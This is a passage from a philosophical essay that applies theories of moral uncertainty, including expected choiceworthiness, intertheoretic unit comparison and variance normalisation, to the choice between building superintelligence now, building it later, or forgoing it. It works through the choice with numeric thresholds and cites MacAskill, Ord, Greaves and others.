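Mogensen points out that extinction carries risks too, since wild animals would live on and a misaligned AI might take humanity's place. He also points out that nobody knows how much happiness and suffering there is in the rest of the universe, so the total is uncertain whatever humanity does. This applies to forgoing as much as to extinction. Suppose that in the running example the rest of the universe has a 20% chance of being worth a million points, a 20% chance of being worth minus a million, and is otherwise worth nothing. At n = 3, building now then scores about 25 points more than forgoing, instead of 1.8 points less. The best and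 worst results of building are no longer the best and worst possible totals, so the risk function weights them much more evenly. When Mogensen adds a similar but far larger uncertainty to Pettigrew's revised model, survival is better than extinction even at n = 21.

People who find it absurd for the decision to depend on distant aliens could apply the risk function only to the difference humanity's choice makes, just as people with bounded views can apply their ceiling only to that difference. The thresholds would then remain 2.9 for building now and 4.2 for building later.

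## How much credence is needed when expected choiceworthiness is maximised

Someone with a credence of 0.7 in classical utilitarianism and 0.3 in strict negative utilitarianism needs a rule for choosing between building superintelligence now and forgoing it, because the two theories rank these options in opposite orders. The best-known rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for it are according to that theory. To apply MEC, a person multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by their credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. In the running example, the person scores building now at 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 5 = 30, building later at 0.7 × 39.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 27.5 and forgoing at 0, so they should build now. The calculation assumes that a point is worth the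 same on both theories, which can affect the result more than the credences do.

### The case for averaging

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximising expected choiceworthiness partly by showing problems with simpler rules. One such rule is to follow whichever theory seems most probable, but what it recommends depends on how finely a person divides up theories. Suppose someone has 60% credence in classical utilitarianism and 40% in strict negative utilitarianism. Under this rule, they should build superintelligence now. If they then notice that classical utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and give each 30%, strict negative utilitarianism becomes the most probable theory. They should now forgo superintelligence, although they have learned nothing new about happiness or suffering.

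Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, but it ignores how much is at stake. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Susan can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She has 50% credence that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and 50% that it doesn't matter at all. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, while each of the other options is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong. Building later is in a similar position in the running example. Both theories rank it second, and neither of the simpler rules would ever choose it.

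Their more direct argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way as empirical uncertainty. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is an empirical matter, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty required different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. Similarly, someone might demand ten hours of bliss to make up for an hour of agony without knowing whether this is because agony is more intense or because it matters more.

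The fact that moral truths are not a matter of chance doesn't undermine this analogy. The digits of π aren't a matter of chance either, but it still makes sense to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth digit is a 7.

MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a risk-weighted rule like Buchak's should replace the plain average, provided the same rule applies to both moral and empirical uncertainty. They tentatively decline to give risk aversion its own credence as a moral theory. They treat a cautious moral theory as a ranking of outcomes combined with a claim about rational choice, and include only the ranking in the average.

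### An argument for giving suffering more weight

Some reasonable moral views give relieving suffering more weight than promoting happiness, and others, such as classical utilitarianism, give them equal weight. MacAskill and colleagues think that no reasonable view gives relieving suffering less weight. If so, any average over the reasonable views gives suffering extra weight, and an uncertain person should choose to relieve suffering more often than a classical utilitarian would. They argue similarly for giving some priority to people who are badly off, since no reasonable view favours helping the well-off instead.

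The argument doesn't require belief in a suffering-focused view. Ord rejects negative utilitarianism, but a person can think a theory is false and still give it 5% credence.

The claim that no reasonable view gives suffering less weight than happiness is open to doubt. Crisp's optimist, who thinks some experience is too good for any suffering to outweigh, may be as reasonable as his pessimist. Even a little credence in views that give suffering less weight can matter. Suppose someone has 80% credence in equal weights, 10% in a suffering weight of 10 and 10% in a suffering weight of one tenth. If the three views agree on how good happiness is, the average weight on suffering is 0.8 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.81. If they agree instead on how bad suffering is, the average weight on happiness is 1.81, which is equivalent to a suffering weight of about 0.55. So the argument can support giving more weight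 to either suffering or happiness, unless views that give happiness more weight are much less credible than views that give suffering more weight. They probably are, because hardly anyone defends them, but MacAskill and colleagues state this premise without arguing for it.

Even if the premise is true, it shows only that the weight should be above 1. Someone with 80% credence in equal weights and 20% in a weight of 3 ends up with a weight of at most 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. In the running example, that person still builds now, since building later becomes better only at a weight of 2.2 and forgoing only at 80. An average cannot exceed the highest weight in it, so forgoing cannot be best for someone who gives no credence to weights above 80.

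In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions a personal estimate from draft work that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods under moral uncertainty. In the running example, anyone who uses a weight in that range should build later, and forgoing is as good as building now only at the top of the range. But if the flourishing future contains 10 units of suffering, the break-even weights fall to 5 for building now and 8.9 for building later. Both are within the range, so the estimate no longer determines which option is best. MacAskill suspects that work to make good futures better generally deserves priority over work on s-risks, partly because s-risks are hard to reduce. That judgement is about where to direct effort, so it doesn't imply that building superintelligence is better than forgoing it.

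### Thresholds for strict negative utilitarianism

Let p be a person's credence in strict negative utilitarianism, with the rest in classical utilitarianism, and suppose that the two theories agree on how bad a unit of suffering is. Building now then has an expected choiceworthiness of

(1 − p) × 45 + p × (−5) = 45 − 50p,

which is below 0 when p is above 90%. Building later scores 39.5 − 40p, which is below 0 when p is above 98.75%. The two are equal when 45 − 50p = 39.5 − 40p, or p = 55%. The best choice is therefore to build now if p is below 55%, build later if it is between 55% and 98.75%, and forgo superintelligence if it is higher still.

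These thresholds are equivalent to the break-even weights. Suffering counts in full on both theories, but happiness counts only on classical utilitarianism, so its value is multiplied by 1 − p. The uncertain person therefore acts like someone who is certain that suffering has 1/(1 − p) times the weight of happiness. Credences of 55%, 90% and 98.75% correspond to weights of 2.2, 10 and 80.

The credence needed also depends on the forecast. If the chance of astronomical suffering from building now is 1% instead of 5%, forgoing is better than building now only if the credence is above 98%. If the chance is 0.01%, the threshold is 99.98%. If the chance is 5% but the flourishing future contains 10 units of suffering, forgoing is better than building now above 80%, and better than building later above about 89%.

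Few people are 90% confident in strict negative utilitarianism, so forgoing superintelligence seems very hard to justify on this calculation, though including less extreme theories can change this conclusion.

### A milder theory with more influence

Consider a theory with a suffering weight of 100. Unlike strict negative utilitarianism, it does give happiness some value. Written as H − 100S, it scores building now at 50 − 500 = −450. If p is now the credence in this theory, building now has an expected choiceworthiness of

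(1 − p) × 45 − p × 450 = 45 − 495p,

so forgoing is better once p is above about 9%.

But the same theory can be written as H/100 − S, because dividing every score by 100 doesn't change how the theory ranks options or gambles. Building now then scores 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, and its expected choiceworthiness is 45 − 49.5p, so forgoing is better only if p is above about 91%.

In the formula H − 100S, a unit of happiness is worth 1, as in classical utilitarianism, but a unit of suffering is 100 times as bad. In H/100 − S, a unit of suffering is worth −1, as in classical utilitarianism, but a unit of happiness is a hundredth as good. The table shows how much credence in the suffering-focused theory each choice requires.

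| Suffering-focused theory | Shared unit | Later beats now above | Forgoing beats now above | Forgoing beats both above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Suffering | 55% | 90% | 98.75% |
| Suffering weight of 100 | Suffering | 56% | 91% | 99.7% |
| Suffering weight of 100 | Happiness | 1.2% | 9.1% | 80% |

When the theories share a unit of happiness, the uncertain person's weight on suffering is the average of the theories' weights, 1 − p + pw. When they share a unit of suffering, the theories' values for happiness are averaged instead, so the weight is 1/(1 − p + p/w). Someone whose credence is split evenly between weights of 1 and 100 therefore gives suffering a weight of 50.5 if the shared unit is happiness, and just under 2 if it is suffering. In the running example, the first weight is a reason to build later and the second is a reason to build now.

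Raising the theory's weight widens the gap. If the theories share a unit of happiness, a credence of 0.9% in the theory is enough for forgoing to beat building now at a weight of 1,000, and about 0.001% is enough at a weight of a million. With a shared unit of suffering, the required credence never falls below 90%, however high the weight. Whether anyone should let credences below 1% decide a choice is a separate problem.

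Strict negative utilitarianism gives happiness no value, so the only thing it can have in common with classical utilitarianism is how bad suffering is. A theory that gives happiness some value can therefore count more heavily in favour of forgoing superintelligence than strict negative utilitarianism does.

### Fixing the common unit

Some philosophers think that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless. A theory's ranking of options and gambles determines its scores except for their scale, which is why dividing by 100 made no difference within the weighted theory. If a theory is nothing more than its ranking, neither 9% nor 91% is correct, and MEC gives no answer.

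MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons between theories are obvious. One utilitarian might count only human welfare, while another also counts animal welfare. It is natural to say that they agree on the value of saving a human life and that the second sees more at stake in the world. It would be odd to insist that human lives matter less on the second theory because it also counts animals.

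This suggests using some part of morality on which two theories agree to set the unit. Forethought finds it plausible that classical and strict negative utilitarianism agree on how bad suffering is, which supports the 90% threshold. But a classical utilitarian and someone with a weight of 100 agree on every choice that involves only happiness and on every choice that involves only suffering. These two kinds of agreement set different units, which can't both be right.

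The same thing happens with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a version that values a life at the square root of its length in years. Extending a life from 16 to 25 years adds 9 units for a utilitarian and 5 − 4 = 1 for the prioritarian. Extending a life from 64 to 73 years also adds 9 for the utilitarian, but only about 0.54 for the prioritarian. Matching the theories on the first case makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian ones, and matching them on the second makes it equal to about 17.

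Structural proposals equalise some feature of the theories' scores, regardless of what the theories are about. The feature might be the gap between the best and worst options or, with variance normalisation, the spread of the scores. These rules always give an answer, but they don't allow one theory to have more at stake in general than another, as the utilitarian theory that counts animals seems to.

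MacAskill and colleagues prefer to think of theories as having scores on a universal scale, so two theories can rank everything identically and still assign different stakes to the same choice. In their example, a person who believed that human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare comes to think that the two matter equally. This person might decide that animals matter 10,000 times more than they had thought, or that humans matter 10,000 times less. On their illustrative scores for a chicken dinner and a vegetarian one, someone unsure which view is right should avoid the chicken once their credence in the new view reaches about 0.9% if animals have gone up in value, or about 99% if humans have gone down.

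They count these as different theories, and think that how much credence each deserves is mostly a question for ordinary moral argument. That seems right for suffering too, because people's reasons for a suffering-focused view often indicate which unit to use. Someone who reflects on an hour of electric-shock torture and concludes that it is far worse than they had realised has revised the value of suffering but not of happiness, so the theories should share a unit of happiness. Someone persuaded by the Epicurean idea that pleasure is no better than the absence of disturbance has revised the value of happiness, so the theories should share a unit of suffering. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that fitting emotions differ in the same way. Horror at the world would make sense for the first person, and disappointment for the second.

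A person moved by both kinds of reason can divide their credence between the two versions. If they divide it equally, forgoing beats building now when their total credence in a suffering weight of 100 is above about 17%. If only a tenth of that credence goes to the version that shares a unit of happiness, the threshold is about 48%, and if only a hundredth does, it is about 83%. MacAskill and colleagues agree that the version with higher stakes will tend to determine the result, but worry about relying on that version when the credence in it is very small.

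By the same arithmetic, a person could reach MacAskill's range of 4 to 10 with 75% to 90% credence in strict negative utilitarianism, or with 3% to 9% credence in a weight of 100 if the theories share a unit of happiness. The range may therefore seem extreme or modest, depending on the theories and units used to reach it.

### What a larger future changes

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with several rivals, including the average view, on which only average wellbeing matters, and presentism, on which only people who already exist (or once did) matter. As the future population grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while the case against the larger population on these rivals stays below some fixed limit. Under MEC, the total view therefore decides the choice if the population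 is large enough, however small a person's credence in that view.

In one of their cases, present people can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, the gain on the total view is 99 times as large as the loss to present people. A credence of about 1% in the total view is then enough to justify the sacrifice for someone whose remaining credence is in presentism.

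Another case compares settling space with staying on Earth. Humanity survives either way, so this case is closer to the choice between building and forgoing superintelligence. Present people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century in order to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average, with a tenth of Earth's population and half the quality of life. The total view favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as presentism opposes it, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement.

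These figures assume that both theories agree on the value of a present person's wellbeing. Greaves and Ord find that structural rules make it considerably harder for the total view to prevail. They also mention that it may be rationally permissible to use any of a wide range of standards for comparing theories, as long as a person settles on one. If so, one person could reasonably use the 9% threshold while another with the same credences uses the 91% threshold.

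An enormous future doesn't necessarily favour building superintelligence, because a theory can withstand the total view if it counts the larger future as worse by an amount that also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that many serious theories do so, but their list doesn't include total views that give suffering extra weight. If the flourishing and terrible futures in the running example were both a million times larger, building now would score 45 million on classical utilitarianism and −5 million on strict negative utilitarianism, and the threshold would still be 90%. Scale matters to this dispute only if it changes the ratio of happiness to suffering, for example because a larger civilisation is harder to police.

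The size of the future does make some other views almost irrelevant to the choice. On presentism, the cures Bostrom hopes for would matter a great deal to people now alive, but their value is negligible next to a galaxy of digital minds. Someone with 50% credence in presentism, 25% in classical utilitarianism and 25% in strict negative utilitarianism therefore chooses almost exactly as if their credence were split evenly between the last two.

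Critical-level views also keep their influence as the population grows. On these views, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's wellbeing is above some positive level. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several critical levels has the same effect as putting all of that credence in their weighted average. For instance, someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 50 acts as if they had 50% credence in a critical level of 10.

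A high enough critical level could favour forgoing superintelligence without any extra weight on suffering. Suppose the two extreme futures in the running example have equally many minds, and the miserable minds are as far below zero as the happy ones are above it. If the critical level is half the wellbeing of a happy mind, the flourishing future is worth 50 and the terrible one −150. Building now then scores 25 − 7.5 = 17.5, and building later scores 20 − 0.75 = 19.25. Forgoing beats building now only if the average critical level is above about 82% of a happy mind's wellbeing, and beats both options only above about 98%. The critical level could be that high relative to the happy minds' wellbeing if builders filled the future with mediocre lives, but this is unlikely if the lives were blissful.

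### Other moral questions that affect the choice

Arguments from moral uncertainty can look decisive because they cover one question at a time. MacAskill and colleagues examine the argument that people who are unsure whether animals matter should be vegetarian, since eating meat might be gravely wrong and avoiding it is at worst a slight loss. The argument assumes that no view counts against being vegetarian. But on the total view, buying beef or lamb may be good, because it leads farmers to raise animals with fairly happy lives. A special diet also takes time and money that could be used to save human lives. MacAskill and colleagues use an estimate of about $3,200 per life saved, so a diet that costs an extra $1.53 a week uses up enough money in 40 years to save one life. Vegetarianism may still be the right choice given these considerations, but whether it is depends on a person's credences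 in many different views.

Forgoing superintelligence can look safe for a similar reason. If the only question is how to weigh suffering, all the danger comes from building. On other moral views, there are strong reasons against forgoing it. MacAskill and colleagues note that no reasonable theory counts knowledge, beauty or great art as bad in itself, so uncertainty about whether they are good in themselves is a reason to promote them. Suppose that, for someone who isn't a strict negative utilitarian, such goods add an expected 25% to the value of flourishing. The credence in strict negative utilitarianism at which building later beats building now rises from 55% to 64%, and the credence at which forgoing beats building now rises from 90% to 92%.

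Population ethics can have a larger effect in the other direction. Nearly all the minds in the running example are new, so someone who accepts the Asymmetry gives their happiness little or no weight and scores the options almost exactly as a strict negative utilitarian does. Credences in the two views can therefore be added together. A person with 20% credence in strict negative utilitarianism, 40% in the Asymmetry and 40% in classical utilitarianism should build later, although neither of the first two credences alone reaches the required 55%. A person can also reach the 90% needed to prefer forgoing to building now without being a convinced negative utilitarian.

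The choice of unit affects these other questions too. Suppose common-sense morality treats killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting die, and someone comes to suspect that the two are equally bad. This could mean that letting die is as bad as they had thought killing was, which would make withholding a cure that superintelligence could provide a terrible wrong. Or it could mean that killing is only as bad as they had thought letting die was, in which case withholding the cure is no worse than they had thought.

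### Uncertainty about whether value has limits

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* applies the same reasoning to someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling or a floor. This person divides their credence equally between three utilitarian views: value has no limits in either direction, it has both a ceiling and a floor, or it has a ceiling but no floor. All three views score extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The worst feasible future scores −10,000 on the view with a ceiling but no floor, and −1 on the other two. A common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on the two views with a ceiling, but only 0.0001 on the view without limits, because such a utopia is so small.

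Averaging these scores unchanged assumes that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views. Forethought considers comparing the views in pairs instead. The view without limits and the view with only a ceiling both count each additional bad in full, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. Making it equally bad requires multiplying every score on the view without limits by 10,000. The best future is plausibly equally good on the two views with a ceiling, so their scores stay the same.

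Forethought illustrates the difference with two options. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the views agree on the value of the best future, the cautious option is better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction, but the ambitious option is much better if Forethought's pairwise comparison is right.

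The running example shows a similar reversal. Suppose again that a civilisation without superintelligence has a 50% chance of becoming a common-sense utopia and is otherwise worth nothing.

| Option | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average if all agree on the best future | Average if compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.45 | 0.45 | −499.5 | −166 | 1,334 |
| Build later | 0.395 | 0.395 | −49.6 | −16 | 1,300 |
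| Forgo | 0.00005 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Forgoing is the best option by the first average and the worst by the second. When the views are compared in pairs, the stakes are almost zero for the view with both a ceiling and a floor. The other two views then give much the same result as classical and strict negative utilitarianism with equal credence. Since 50% is just below the 55% threshold, building now ranks slightly above building later.

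Forethought rejects the assumption that the views agree on the best future because it makes their influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. The assumption implausibly implies that this discovery should have led someone considering an ordinary choice, with effects of a known size, to give the view without limits less than a billionth of its previous influence.

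Comparing the views in pairs avoids this, though the result depends on where the views are assumed to agree. If the view without limits instead agrees with the others on the value of a common-sense utopia, its scores must be multiplied by 8,000 rather than 10,000. Building later then beats building now by 1,037 to 1,034, and forgoing scores 0.4. Under the original pairwise comparison, forgoing becomes the best choice only if someone's credence in the view with a ceiling and no floor reaches about 80 times their credence in the view without limits.

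## Giving each theory an equal say by variance normalisation

A person unsure between classical utilitarianism and a suffering weight of 100 needs a credence of either 9% or 91% in the latter to prefer forgoing superintelligence to building it now, depending on where they assume the theories agree. Variance normalisation does not need this assumption. It rescales the theories so that each one's scores for the options have the same variance, then maximises expected choiceworthiness as before.

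### The principle of equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, base the method on the principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which a person has equal credence should have equal influence over that person's decisions. They show that a choice of unit can easily violate this principle by making the person's credences hardly matter. If someone is unsure whether total or average wellbeing matters, and assumes that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view settles almost every real choice about population, because real populations are so large. If they instead assume that the theories agree about worlds of 10^100 people, the average view settles almost all of these choices.

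To normalise a theory, a person

1. calculates the mean of its scores for the options,
2. subtracts that mean from each score,
3. calculates the variance, which is the average of the squared differences from the mean, and
4. divides each difference by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Every theory's scores now have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each theory still ranks the options in the same order, and a gap between two scores that was twice as large as another is still twice as large. The person then applies MEC to the new scores. A theory that scores all options equally has a standard deviation of 0, so the person leaves its scores unchanged, and they cannot affect the choice.

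### A choice between two options

Suppose the only options are building now and forgoing, and a theory gives the better of them a score of a and the worse a score of b. Both scores lie (a − b)/2 from their mean of (a + b)/2, so their standard deviation is (a − b)/2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into +1 and −1. The gap between them is then 2, whatever a and b were.

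Let q be a person's total credence in theories that favour forgoing, with the rest in theories that favour building. Forgoing then scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and building scores 1 − 2q. Forgoing scores higher exactly when q is above 50%.

The required credence no longer depends on the size of the stakes. It would still be 50% if the flourishing future were a million times better. It would also stay at 50% if the chance of astronomical suffering fell from 5% to 0.01%, because a strict negative utilitarian would still rank building below forgoing. With a shared unit of suffering, the same fall in risk raised the required credence from 90% to 99.98%.

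It also no longer matters how someone writes the theory with a suffering weight of 100, since building now becomes −1 either way. The drawback is an abrupt switch at the break-even weight of 10. A theory with a weight of 9.9 counts fully for building and one with 10.1 counts fully for forgoing, although they barely disagree.

### Adding the option of building later

With three options, the sizes of the gaps between each theory's scores start to matter. The table shows the running example's scores before and after normalisation.

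| Option | Classical: original | Classical: normalised | Strict negative: original | Strict negative: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 45 | 0.84 | −5 | −1.41 |
| Build later | 39.5 | 0.57 | −0.5 | 0.59 |
| Forgo | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | 0.82 |

Building now scores 0.27 higher than building later under classical utilitarianism, but 2.00 lower under strict negative utilitarianism. Let p be the credence in the strict negative view, with the rest in the classical one. Building later is better than building now when 2.00p > 0.27(1 − p), or p is above about 12%. Forgoing is better than building later when 0.22p > 1.97(1 − p), or p is above about 90%. Building later is the best option between these two thresholds.

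The thresholds were 55% and 98.75% when the two theories shared a unit of suffering. Variance normalisation lowers them because the classical scores have a standard deviation of about 20 and the strict negative ones only 2.25. Equalising these standard deviations has the same effect as assuming that a unit of suffering is 8.9 times as bad on strict negative utilitarianism as on classical utilitarianism. A modest credence in the strict view is then enough to rule out building now, but forgoing is still favoured only at a high credence, because even a strict negative utilitarian sees little difference between forgoing and building with safeguards.

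A less extreme theory has less influence on that last comparison. If the suffering-focused theory has a weight of 100 instead, building later still overtakes building now at about 12%, but forgoing overtakes building later only at about 98%.

### Why equalise the variance?

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range across theories, where a theory's range is the gap between its best and worst options. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that this was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the mean and the worst option, or between the best option and the mean.

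Those two alternatives treat mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one theory scores 99 options at 0 and one at −100, and another scores 99 at 0 and one at +100. The gap between the best option and the mean is 1 on the first theory and 99 on the second, so equalising it makes the first theory 99 times as influential. Equalising the gap between the mean and the worst option does the reverse. Variance normalisation treats the two theories alike because their variances are already equal. This matters for suffering-focused views, because a theory on which outcomes can be extremely bad but only slightly good resembles the first theory.

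Normalising by range treats mirror images alike but ignores everything between the extremes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone with 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save the person's family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as wrong on the first as causing those ten billion lives of agony is on the second, so the person must tell the truth, even if their credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%. Equalising the variance instead weakens theories that put almost every option at one of two extremes. If one theory scores half of 100 options at +1 and half at −1, and another scores one at +1, one at −1 and the rest at 0, equalising their variance makes the gap between best and worst about seven times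 as large on the second theory as on the first.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give two formal arguments. In the first, each theory is a point in space, with one coordinate for its score on each option. Theories that score all options equally form a straight line and have no influence on any choice. We can therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. In the running example, classical utilitarianism lies about 34.7 units away and strict negative utilitarianism about 3.9. Giving them equal influence means rescaling their scores so that both theories are the same distance from the line.

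The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one extra vote changes the result of an election. If we add a tiny amount of credence to a theory without knowing how the rest is divided, the chance that this changes the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between their values on that theory. If the choice does change, the improvement by the theory's own standards equals that gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the values.

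Neither argument is conclusive. The first supports equalising the average distance from the median option if we measure distance by adding up the separate differences, and equalising the range if we measure it by the largest difference. The second supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options if only the chance of tipping the choice matters, and not the size of the improvement. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer variance because it is the only measure that both arguments can support, and because each supports it under the assumption they find most natural.

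This dispute makes little difference to the choice about superintelligence. With only three options, the range and the two other averages are always proportional to one another, so in the running example they all make the strict negative view's unit 9 times as large instead of 8.9. The thresholds remain about 12% and 90%.

### A case with three views

Suppose someone has 40% credence in classical utilitarianism, 25% in strict negative utilitarianism and 35% in a common-sense view that scores building later at 1, forgoing at 0.5 and building now at 0. If building later is impossible, the common-sense and strict negative views both favour forgoing, so forgoing wins by 60% to 40%.

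If building later is possible, the common-sense scores become 1.22 for building later, 0 for forgoing and −1.22 for building now. Multiplying by the credences gives these totals:

| Option | Classical (40%) | Strict negative (25%) | Common sense (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.34 | −0.35 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Build later | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Forgo | −0.56 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.36 |

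Building later wins easily. It would also win two-way choices against building now, by 60% to 40%, and against forgoing, by 75% to 25%. Forgoing won the first contest because the best option was missing, so the change of winner is not paradoxical. A majority for forgoing over building now is therefore weak support for a permanent ban, unless there is good reason to think that nobody could build superintelligence more safely by waiting.

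The result is harder to accept if common sense favours forgoing. Ordinary moral judgements are divided between waiting and forgoing, so suppose that the common-sense view scores forgoing at 1 and building later at 0.5. Views with 60% of the credence now rank forgoing first, and it would beat building later by 60% to 40% if those were the only options. Adding building now as a third option reverses that order, even though building now comes last, and building later beats forgoing by 0.37 to 0.07.

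There is a reasonable explanation. With two options, the method uses only each theory's ranking of them. On strict negative utilitarianism, the gap between building later and forgoing is small compared with the gap between either of them and building now. The method can take this into account once building now is included, even though nobody should choose that option.

### When a bad option distorts the scale

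This explanation is less convincing when the extra option is worse than others on every theory. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine an administrator who is unsure whether animals count morally and receives four grant applications. The applications are for cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, the eradication of a disease that harms people and some animals, and migraine research that would inject rats with huge numbers of random chemicals. With their numbers and equal credence in the two theories, variance normalisation ranks eradicating the disease first if the rat research is left out, but cash transfers first if it is included. The rat research is so bad for animals that it raises the variance of the theory that counts them, so normalising shrinks that theory's gaps between the other three options.

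The same thing can happen with superintelligence. The running example could also include a reckless plan, with a 30% chance of flourishing and a 40% chance of astronomical suffering. This plan scores −10 on classical utilitarianism and −40 on strict negative utilitarianism, so it is the worst option on both. With it included, building later beats building now only above 46% credence in strict negative utilitarianism, up from 12%, and forgoing beats building later only above 98%, up from 90%. Someone with 25% credence in strict negative utilitarianism would switch from building later to building now only because a more dangerous plan was added.

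Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by equalising the variance only after removing every option that some alternative beats on one theory and at least matches on the others. This excludes the reckless plan and restores the thresholds of 12% and 90%. A losing option can still have some effect, since building now is the best option on classical utilitarianism and therefore stays in.

The thresholds also depend on how options are counted. If ten companies could each build superintelligence now, and each counted as a separate option, the thresholds would become 15% and 92%. MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option needs a weight, and that dividing one option into ten also divides its weight, so the number of companies makes no difference. But someone still has to choose the original weights, and anyone who gave the option of building now ten times the weight of each alternative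 would also get 15% and 92%.

### Available options or all conceivable ones

The normalisation so far has been the narrow form of the method, which covers only the options available in one decision. The broad form equalises the spread of each theory's scores across all the decisions a person might face, weighting each decision by the probability, before any evidence, that the person would face it.

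MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad form, partly because every narrow method can lead to circular recommendations. Their proof uses three theories, which could be these views about superintelligence:

- 40% credence in a view that ranks forgoing first, building later second and building now last.
- 30% in a view that ranks building now first, forgoing second and building later last, perhaps from fear of the authority needed to enforce a delay.
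- 30% in a view that ranks building later first, building now second and forgoing last.

In two-way choices, building later beats building now by 70% to 30%, forgoing beats building later by 70% to 30%, and building now beats forgoing by 60% to 40%. A government that compared the options in pairs could keep switching between them forever. If it considered all three at once, and each view placed its second choice midway in value between its first and third, forgoing would win.

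*Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, tentatively favours the narrow form. The main practical reason it gives is that nobody can say where an option ranks among all conceivable ones, whereas people can at least roughly compare the options in front of them. MacAskill and colleagues also worry less in the book about inconsistent choices between different sets of options. They cite work arguing that people with circular preferences need not accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Voters can exploit such inconsistencies by misreporting their rankings, which moral theories cannot do. The article with Cotton-Barratt answers the practical worry by saying that it aims only to describe what makes a choice correct, not to provide a procedure that people can follow.

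In the running example, the broad form's thresholds depend heavily on how much happiness and suffering vary across all conceivable options. If they vary independently and by equal amounts, classical utilitarianism's scores have twice the variance of strict negative utilitarianism's, so normalisation makes the strict view's unit √2, or about 1.41, times as large. Building later then beats building now above 46% credence in the strict view, and forgoing beats building later above 98%, which is fairly close to the results for a shared unit of suffering. But if happiness varies ten times as much as suffering, the thresholds are 11% and 89%, close to those of the narrow form. It is hard to see how anyone could find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

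With the broad form, at least, a newly proposed reckless plan doesn't change the result, because the plan was already among the conceivable options. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the result still depends on whether the set of all possible options contains such plans, and it seems better for the result not to depend on that.

### Real differences in stakes

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that giving theories equal say makes a decision-maker ignore differences in stakes that ought to matter. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding argument for helping people in severe need and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches people to take it easy. It seems obvious that this person should spend far more time and money on helping others than on bowling, yet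 normalisation gives Dudeism just as much influence. More generally, if there is a 50% chance that one option is extremely important and a 50% chance that an incompatible option would be slightly better, a person should choose the first.

The objection applies to superintelligence. Suppose someone has 49% credence that building it now would be an atrocity and 51% credence in a view on which building is very slightly better than forgoing. If these are the only two options, variance normalisation recommends building.

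One reply is that the method applies only when there is no fact about how the theories' units compare. MacAskill and colleagues defend it for such cases, so on their account it cannot hide a real difference in stakes. If the theories are comparable, people should use the true comparison. This answers Baker's abstract case, which stipulates that one duty is much more important than the other, but it also limits when the method can be used. If classical and strict negative utilitarianism share a unit of suffering, their thresholds are 55% and 98.75%, not 12% and 90%. The method is easier to justify when common-sense morality is involved, because there is no obvious exchange rate between a rule against endangering people without their consent and a quantity of happiness.

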